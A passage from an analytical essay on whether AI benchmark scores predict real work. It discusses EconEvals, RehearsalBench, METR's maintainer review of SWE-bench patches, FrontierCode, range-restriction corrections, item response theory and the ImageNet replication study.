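Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, used more varied models and a criterion closer to paid work. They cite an estimate that mathematics and coding take up about 40% of benchmarking effort, although related occupations make up only 3.5% of American jobs. Their set of tests, EconEvals, covers the whole American labor market. For this comparison, they used an AI model to write 50 questions for each of 43 occupations. Ten models answered the questions, and an AI judge compared each answer with a reference model's.

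Models' EconEvals scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with their scores for the same occupations on GDPval, in which experts compare a model's document or spreadsheet with one made by a professional. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though two of the nine results were not statistically significant.

The ten models ranged from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All came out within about a year of each other, so mixing old and new models contributes little to the 0.67 correlation. But the study left out some frontier models to save money, so its results are less informative about choosing among the very best. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces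 the effect of chance in the questions but not in the choice of models, because the same ten appear every time.

GDPval is also only a stand-in for real work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes its self-contained deliverables as a proxy for part of what an occupation involves. An accountant, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, chase missing receipts and deal with objections. Wan and colleagues' study therefore shows that a cheap test predicts a more realistic and much more expensive one. This is still useful, since they put the cost of their questions below $1,000 and estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000. Zhu's prediction of GDPval scores from 11 other benchmarks also used no criterion outside the benchmarks.

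### Twelve models and 33 real changes

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) used actual outcomes as its criterion. It simulates the call centers of fictional banks. Models forecast how changes such as fewer staff or an AI voice agent would affect waiting times, abandoned calls and other results. For each forecast, they also give a range that should contain the true effect 80% of the time. The scoring rewards narrow ranges but penalizes those that miss the true effect.

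The models then made the same kind of forecast for 33 changes at real organizations: 16 at software teams adopting AI coding tools, 9 at government contact centers, 6 in randomized workplace trials, and 2 at a US bank's call center. The researchers disguised the cases and excluded 29 model-case pairs in which the model seemed to know the outcome already.

The comparison covered twelve models, from GPT-6 Astra down to small ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their rankings on the benchmark and on the real changes had a correlation of 0.92. In 89% of pairs, the model that ranked higher on the benchmark was also the better real-world forecaster. Choosing by price was right for 67% of pairs and choosing by the LMArena leaderboard for 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark's result is more impressive because two thirds of the real changes had nothing to do with contact centers.

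The 0.92 depends heavily on the two changes at the US bank. Without them the correlation falls to 0.73, and the squared differences between the rankings more than triple. Unrelated rankings of 12 models would reach 0.73 less than 1% of the time, so a real link very probably remains, but two cases out of 33 should not have this much influence. Both also come from the bank whose records the researchers had used to check their simulator, which they had built from another bank's data. When Siddiqui and Perera redrew the set of real changes at random many times, 95% of the correlations fell between 0.50 and 0.92.

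The real changes also separate the models rather poorly. If all the models were equally good forecasters, differences as large as those observed would occur about 7% of the time. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last. A benchmark that sorted models into the correct groups but ordered them at random within each group would still have an expected rank correlation of 0.88. The study is therefore good evidence that the benchmark separates strong forecasters from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can identify the best of the top five.

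A model can raise its score by judging its own uncertainty well, and models that judged it well in the simulation tended to do so on the real changes too. Forecasting is also only part of a manager's job, and nobody has yet tested whether the plans these models recommend would work in a real call center.

### Code that passes the tests

A software project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and passed the tests on 32% to 66% of the 95 tasks.

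Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The models passed the tests on a little over half of the tasks, but their adjusted acceptance rate was about a third, an average gap of 24 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

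Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient in that respect.

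Automatic tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and would have accepted one for only one of those tasks. That is far fewer than the audit might suggest, but the sample is small, and OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with.

METR stresses that benchmarks can still help compare models. In its data, scores clearly separated the much weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the rest. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 tasks, which is too close to rank them, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Five models are too few to show how often this happens. All five are more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

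### Putting the maintainers' standards into the test

The coding company Cognition tried to close this gap by building the maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 software projects wrote the 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also specified which faults would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others are graded on quality.

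The standards are strict. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest another way. The user would see the same text, but the solution fails because a later change to the function could break it. A maintainer might have fixed this with one comment, so a score of zero doesn't always mean the work was useless.

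The table compares FrontierCode with SWE-bench Pro, a repair benchmark that uses only automatic tests. The SWE-bench Pro scores are Anthropic's, as reported by Vellum, and the FrontierCode score for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. All date from June 2026.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
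| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The four models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which is encouraging for anyone who uses SWE-bench Pro to choose between them. But a model that scores 80% on one scores 29% on the other.

Much of that drop comes from the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out to about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. Estimating how much of a project's work the model can do would require knowing how common each kind of task is in that project.

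In FrontierCode, software and an AI judge apply the maintainers' criteria, so its scores also don't record real decisions by maintainers. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because the version changed, we can't tell how much of the rise from 29.3% is real improvement.

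### A perfect ranking with a low success rate

People often confuse the claim that benchmark scores rank models correctly for some kind of work with the claim that a model with a given score will do that work well. The ranking can be perfect even if none of the models does the work well.

| Model | Benchmark score | Real tasks done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 4% |
| C | 80% | 6% |
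| D | 90% | 8% |
| E | 95% | 9% |

The rank correlation is 1, and so is the ordinary correlation, because every five extra points on the benchmark go with exactly one more point on the job. Someone who has to use one of these models should choose E, but E still fails 91% of the tasks. A correlation doesn't measure how often the models fail, because it stays the same if we divide every success rate by ten.

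Benchmark scores can also accurately predict how well a model will do without helping anyone choose between models, as when several models all score about 90% and all do about 90% of the work acceptably.

Every model that RehearsalBench ranked overestimated how many more repeat calls an AI voice agent would cause in the simulation, typically by a factor of about five. A manager who used the ranking to pick the best forecaster would still have gotten a badly inflated figure.

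Predicting a success rate requires data on how well models with similar scores do the same kind of work, and extrapolating beyond those scores is risky. Suppose a new model passes 90% of the tests on SWE-bench Verified. If METR's 24-point gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance still applies, the model's adjusted acceptance rate would be 66%. If maintainers instead accept the same proportion of passing changes as in METR's study, it would be about 51%. The study's five models all had test scores of 66% or less, so we can't tell from their results which estimate is closer.

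How high the success rate needs to be depends on the cost of checking. If it takes c minutes to check a model's attempt and t minutes to do the task by hand, letting the model try first takes

c + (1 − p)t

minutes on average, where p is the chance that the attempt is acceptable. This saves time whenever p is greater than c/t. For a one-hour task that takes ten minutes to check, a model that succeeds a third of the time cuts the average from 60 minutes to 50. If checking takes half an hour, the same model raises it to 70. The calculation assumes that the checker catches every bad attempt, so where mistakes are easy to miss or expensive, the success rate has to be higher.

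## How can one check whether selection explains a benchmark result?

Anyone with average scores for a set of models can run the first three checks below. The others need results for each item, the text of the items, or the builder's records of what was thrown out. SWE-bench's maintainers are unusually open and publish how every submission did on every task. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used those records to audit 254 submissions without running any models.

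### State which models and which items

Anyone making a claim about a benchmark should specify the populations of models and items it covers. For example, one could test whether, among models released in 2026, scores on a given set of repair tasks correlate with how often maintainers accept those models' changes. Nobody can test the claim that a benchmark "correlates with useful coding", because it specifies neither population.

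Models may be the wrong unit of analysis. Each submission to SWE-bench Verified combines a model with a scaffold, and Liu and colleagues found nine scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. It solved 168 of the 500 tasks with the worst scaffold and 317 with the best, a range of 30 percentage points, whereas the thirty best submissions on the leaderboard are within 9 points of each other. Only 61 of the 134 submissions carry a single usable label for the model. A correlation across this leaderboard therefore describes submissions and cannot be reliably converted into a correlation across models.

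The choice of population also affects which abilities an analysis can find. The ADeLe Team points out that a factor analysis will miss an ability shared by nearly all models of a generation, because that ability explains none of the differences between them. It will also miss an ability that nearly all of them lack. The team thinks this is one reason some studies of language models found a single factor and another found three.

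Naming the population of models can settle some disagreements, since two analysts who report correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 may both be right about different sets of models. But it doesn't show whether selection distorted a result.

### Recompute the correlation within one release window

If a high correlation comes from mixing old models with new ones, it should fall when the analyst uses only models released within, say, six months of each other. Alternatively, the analyst can adjust for release date, which keeps more models. Either way, the analyst should report the number of models and the standard deviation of their scores alongside the correlation.

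The standard deviation helps distinguish between two causes of a low correlation. If the models in the window differ widely on both benchmarks and the correlation is still low, the original figure mostly reflected progress over time. If the models barely differ, noise alone could explain the low correlation. Liu and colleagues estimated the reliability of SWE-bench Verified results from their consistency across tasks, and found 0.994 for all 134 submissions, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. Two benchmarks with a reliability of 0.475 each would correlate at only about 0.475 even if they measured the same ability.

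To see whether two particular models differ, it helps to ignore the tasks that both solve or both fail. If b is the number of tasks that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves, the difference is larger than chance would normally produce when

|b − c| > 1.96 √(b + c)

Neighboring submissions in the top thirty typically have different results on 61 tasks, but their totals differ by just one. With 61 such tasks, the totals would have to differ by more than 15, or about 3 percentage points, to pass a significance test. None of the 29 neighboring pairs passed. On the larger SWE-bench Test set, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 submissions with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs passed, so this type of task can separate submissions that are far enough apart. Two submissions that fail the test may still differ by an amount too small to detect with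 500 tasks.

Using a single release window also avoids the assumption that a benchmark works the same way for old and new models. *The Price of Intelligence* tested this assumption for the benchmarks that link older and newer models on its capability scale. Six of the nine it could test showed differential functioning, meaning that models of equal estimated ability scored differently depending on their release year. Contamination or other differences between generations could cause this.

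Leaving out those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. The paper uses those distances to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, and in one version of the calculation the estimate fell from 59% a year to 32%. Someone who compared only the two rankings would have missed this effect.

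### Correct for range only when the conditions hold

Thorndike's Case II formula assumes that selection was on the score itself. It also assumes that the slope and scatter are constant, which usually fails when scores are near 100%. Using the formula requires the SD ratio u for the population the claim is about. Running the weaker models and calculating the correlation directly is better where possible.

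An analyst who has a full table of scores can test a correction for range restriction by removing the weaker half of the models, applying the formula to the rest, and checking whether it recovers the correlation in the full table. Johnson and colleagues ran a similar test with Scottish schoolchildren and got disappointing results. A correction isn't worth using if it fails this test, and even if it passes on last year's models, it could still fail on this year's.

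Correcting a correlation also adds no information. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.30 across ten strong models, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.78. With a u of 0.4, the formula raises the correlation to 0.62, but the interval becomes −0.74 to 0.95. A paper that reported only the 0.62 would hide that the data are compatible with both a strong negative and a strong positive correlation.

### Keep the discarded items

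Imagine that a builder starts with 1,000 items, discards the 800 that a filter model answered correctly, and publishes the other 200. A new model solves 25% of the published items. The builder kept the discarded items too, and the model solves 90% of those. Its score on the whole pool is

(0.25 × 200 + 0.90 × 800) / 1,000 = 77%

Both figures are accurate. The 25% describes the items that the filter model got wrong, and the 77% describes everything the question writers submitted.

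Running each model on a random sample of the 800 discarded items is enough. If the model solves 90 out of a random 100, the estimate for the pool is still 77%, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. That takes 300 items in total. Drawing 300 items at random from the original pool would have given a slightly better margin of 4.0 points, but would have included only about 60 of the hard items. Storing a sample of the discards therefore loses little precision and lets the builder use one benchmark both to estimate accuracy on the pool and to test models on hard items.

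The filter model needs more care because of regression to the mean. Suppose its chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the builder discards the items it solves, which are half of the total. On a retest, it will solve about a third of the kept items and two thirds of the discarded ones, which correctly averages to 50%. But if the builder reruns the model only on the kept items and assumes it still solves all the discarded ones, the estimate will be 67%. The scores on the kept and discarded items have to come from the same run, or both from new runs.

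The builder's log should record each version of an item, which models attempted it, what they answered, and why it was dropped. The reason matters because the pool should include items dropped for being too easy but not those reviewers rejected as faulty. Someone also has to check the official answers to the sampled discards. These are less likely to be wrong than the answers to kept items, since a model matched them, but a model and a question writer can make the same mistake.

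Reweighting can only estimate results for the pool of questions from which the benchmark was selected. If the question writers were trying to defeat AI models, as they were for Humanity's Last Exam, that pool is already harder than the subject as a whole, and reweighting its items can't show how much harder.

### Use several filter models and score them separately

Filtering a benchmark with models from several developers reduces the influence of any one model's weaknesses, but the table of scores should still list the filter models in a separate section.

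With a complete log, the builder can also measure the penalty. Suppose models A, B and C serve as filters, and the benchmark keeps the 240 items that all three fail. The log shows that B and C both failed another 60 items, which the builder dropped only because A solved them. Those 300 items are the benchmark that B and C would have produced without A. In fresh runs, A and an outside model D get these results (the numbers are invented):

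| Items | A solves | D solves |
|---|---|---|
| The 240 in the benchmark | 24 (10%) | 48 (20%) |
| The 60 dropped because of A | 50 (83%) | 24 (40%) |
| All 300 | 74 (25%) | 72 (24%) |

D scores twice as high as A on the published benchmark, but the two score the same on the items chosen without A's involvement, so D's lead came from the filter. That lead would have been more credible if D had stayed ahead on all 300 items.

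A can be compared fairly only with models that were not used in the filtering. To compare A with B, the builder would need items selected using only C's failures. If all developers train on much the same text, their models may share blind spots, and adding another model family to the filter would then change very little.

### Find where the test separates models

A benchmark can be precise about average models and vague about the best ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, shows where on the ability scale a test is precise. It treats each answer as the result of the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a standard version with two numbers per item:

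P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Epoch's capabilities index uses the same curve, but for whole benchmarks instead of single items. *P* is the chance of a right answer, *θ* (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which psychologists call discrimination.

The item's information about a model of ability θ is

I(θ) = a² P (1 − P)

An item's information is largest when P is 50%, where ability equals difficulty. We learn little from an item that a model will almost certainly get right, because the result is predictable. If the items are independent given ability, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A plot of the total against ability is the test's information curve.

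Here are the standard errors for two invented tests, each with 200 items that have a discrimination of 1. Every item in the first test has a difficulty of 0. In the second, half the items have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 3.

| Ability of the model | Standard error, all items at 0 | Standard error, half at 0 and half at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
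| 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

The first test is better for models near 0, but for a model at 4 its error is more than twice as large as the second test's. No set of 200 such items is best for all models. A builder who filters with a strong model shifts the items toward higher difficulty, which improves precision for even stronger models and reduces it for the rest.

*The Price of Intelligence* calculated information curves for five benchmarks with item-level data: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, a set of chess puzzles, a mock mathematics competition and a test of factual knowledge. Every curve peaked below the ability of the top tenth of the models, and the paper describes each benchmark as least informative about the strongest models. This is what one would expect of aging tests, but each curve is based on only 10 to 30 models. For the chess puzzles, the abilities estimated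 from the items barely correlated (0.10) with the paper's overall capability scale.

Liu and colleagues found the same thing in 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The test gives 2.3 times as much information about a median submission as about one in the top ten. The top ten all solve 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail 51, so only the remaining 164 can separate them. High discrimination doesn't guarantee that a task will be useful at the top. The tasks that no longer separate the top ten have a higher average discrimination than the 164 (2.52 against 1.82). They separate 2023 submissions from 2025 submissions very well but don't help compare two strong ones from 2025.

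Dropping the uninformative tasks doesn't help separate neighboring submissions either. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty using only the 209 tasks where the top twenty still differ, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but they could not separate any neighboring pair. They estimate that separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. It would take far fewer tasks if the differences between strong submissions more consistently favored one of them.

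Combining many benchmarks can remove a weakness that each one has in measuring the strongest models. On the overall scale in *The Price of Intelligence*, the typical standard error falls from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth, mainly because the strongest models have results on more benchmarks. A reader comparing two leading models should therefore check how many benchmarks they share before considering the curve of any one benchmark.

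Information curves also depend on which models were used to estimate them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that an item's difficulty depends on how capable the models that fail it are, so it estimates difficulty using models with a wide range of ability. In a small sample, an item may happen to separate the strong models from the weak ones perfectly, which makes its best-fitting discrimination infinite.

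Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how serious this problem is by randomly splitting up to 192 models into halves. The 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept 28% of their discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports a related problem at the extremes of ability, where single best estimates put the information of many items near zero. Averaging over the uncertainty in the items' difficulty largely avoids this. For models at the 75th percentile, the two methods tended to rank items in opposite orders (a correlation of −0.40).

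With the same theory, one can calculate how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, and so flag a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones. An improbable pattern is a warning that the total score is a poor summary of that model, but it doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a real gap in ability, contamination or faulty items.

### Test small item sets on stronger models

Running a full benchmark is expensive, so researchers often choose a small set of items that predicts the full score well. They choose these items using older models, so the choice depends on which models were included. To check whether this affects the result, researchers can choose the items without using the strongest models, then test how well those items predict the strongest models' full scores.

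Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, did this for 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 items per new model. In one version of the experiment, they divided the models into old and new at random. In the other, they treated the weakest half as old and the strongest 30% as new. The most accurate method in the random version was to try 10,000 random sets of items and keep the one that predicted best.

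In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) ran a similar test on seven benchmarks with a newer method, which selects items that predict the total score but overlap little with each other. They used a tenth of the items and 30 old models. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Study and method | New models similar to old | New models stronger |
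|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: best of 10,000 sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues: average on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Bowyer and colleagues: selected items | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Bowyer and colleagues: average on random items | 2.8 | 3.1 |

In both studies, the carefully chosen items predicted scores much better than random ones for familiar kinds of model, but much worse for stronger models. Bowyer and colleagues' method tends to select items of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may solve all of them. The prediction formula was not fitted to such models, so it tends to predict too low a score. Their method was more accurate when they held out whole families of models instead of the strongest ones, which suggests that a jump in ability reduces accuracy more than an unfamiliar developer does.

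Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which they ran the new model on random items, predicted its results on the remaining items from the old models' results, and corrected the predictions by their average error on the random items. This method's error was 3.3 points for similar models and 4.0 for stronger ones, which was lower than the plain average's error in both cases, but only slightly for the stronger models. A builder could run a model on a small random sample of discarded items and use the same method to estimate its score on the whole pool.

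Including newer reference models helps too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from other scores, found smaller errors when the data included recently released models. A small item set that passes this check today will need another check when the next generation of models is released.

### Label items by the abilities they require

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) describes items by what they require, whereas all the checks so far describe them by how models perform on them. Its first version has 18 scales, including attention, reasoning, knowledge of particular sciences and the time a person would need. A written rubric defines the levels of each scale, so an item's label doesn't depend on which models are on the leaderboard.

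The ADeLe Team compared the labels of 14 benchmarks with the abilities their makers said the benchmarks measured. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of all claimed or measured abilities that were both claimed and measured. The share was highest for the science benchmark SciBench, at 40%. It was 17% for MMLU-Pro and zero for nine of the 14.

A benchmark with a figure of zero can still be useful, because a test can predict something people care about without isolating the ability it is named for. One of the nine zeros is a benchmark made from the SAT, and SAT scores do predict college grades.

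The labels can also predict success on individual items. The team summarized how 15 models did at each level of each scale and used this to estimate each model's chance of success on new items. Given a random item that a model solved and a random item that it failed, the solved item had the higher estimated chance 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are for kinds of task that were not used to make the estimates. The team tested its own method, and the strongest model it included was OpenAI's o1, so another team should repeat the test with current models.

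To check for selection, a benchmark's builder could label both the kept and the discarded items on the 18 scales. If the kept items require much more specialist knowledge but no more reasoning, a low score on them is weak evidence of poor reasoning. If models still do far worse on kept items than on discarded items with the same labels, the filter selected for something the scales don't capture, such as ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys.

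### The second ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and for years it was the main test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder than that researchers had tuned their models to the old test over the years. If some models had benefited more than others from such tuning, one would expect their ranking to change on the new test, but it barely did.

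Recht and colleagues had tried to prevent that by matching the new images to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who said an image showed the category on its label. The choice of images greatly affected accuracy. When they instead took only the images with the highest selection frequencies, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection frequencies were noisy, and the old and new images came from pools of different quality. Suppose 90% of people would accept a clear image and 50% would accept an unclear one, and that 80% of the old pool is clear but only 30% of the new pool is. An image that 7 out of 10 workers accepted is then probably a clear one with bad luck if it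 comes from the old pool, and an unclear one with good luck if it comes from the new pool. On average, 76% of people would accept such an image from the old pool but only 57% from the new pool, even though both images have the same measured selection frequency.

After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Noise in choosing the images had caused more than half of the apparent drop. Since the models kept nearly the same order on both tests, the mistake affected conclusions about how well they recognized images much more than conclusions about which was best.
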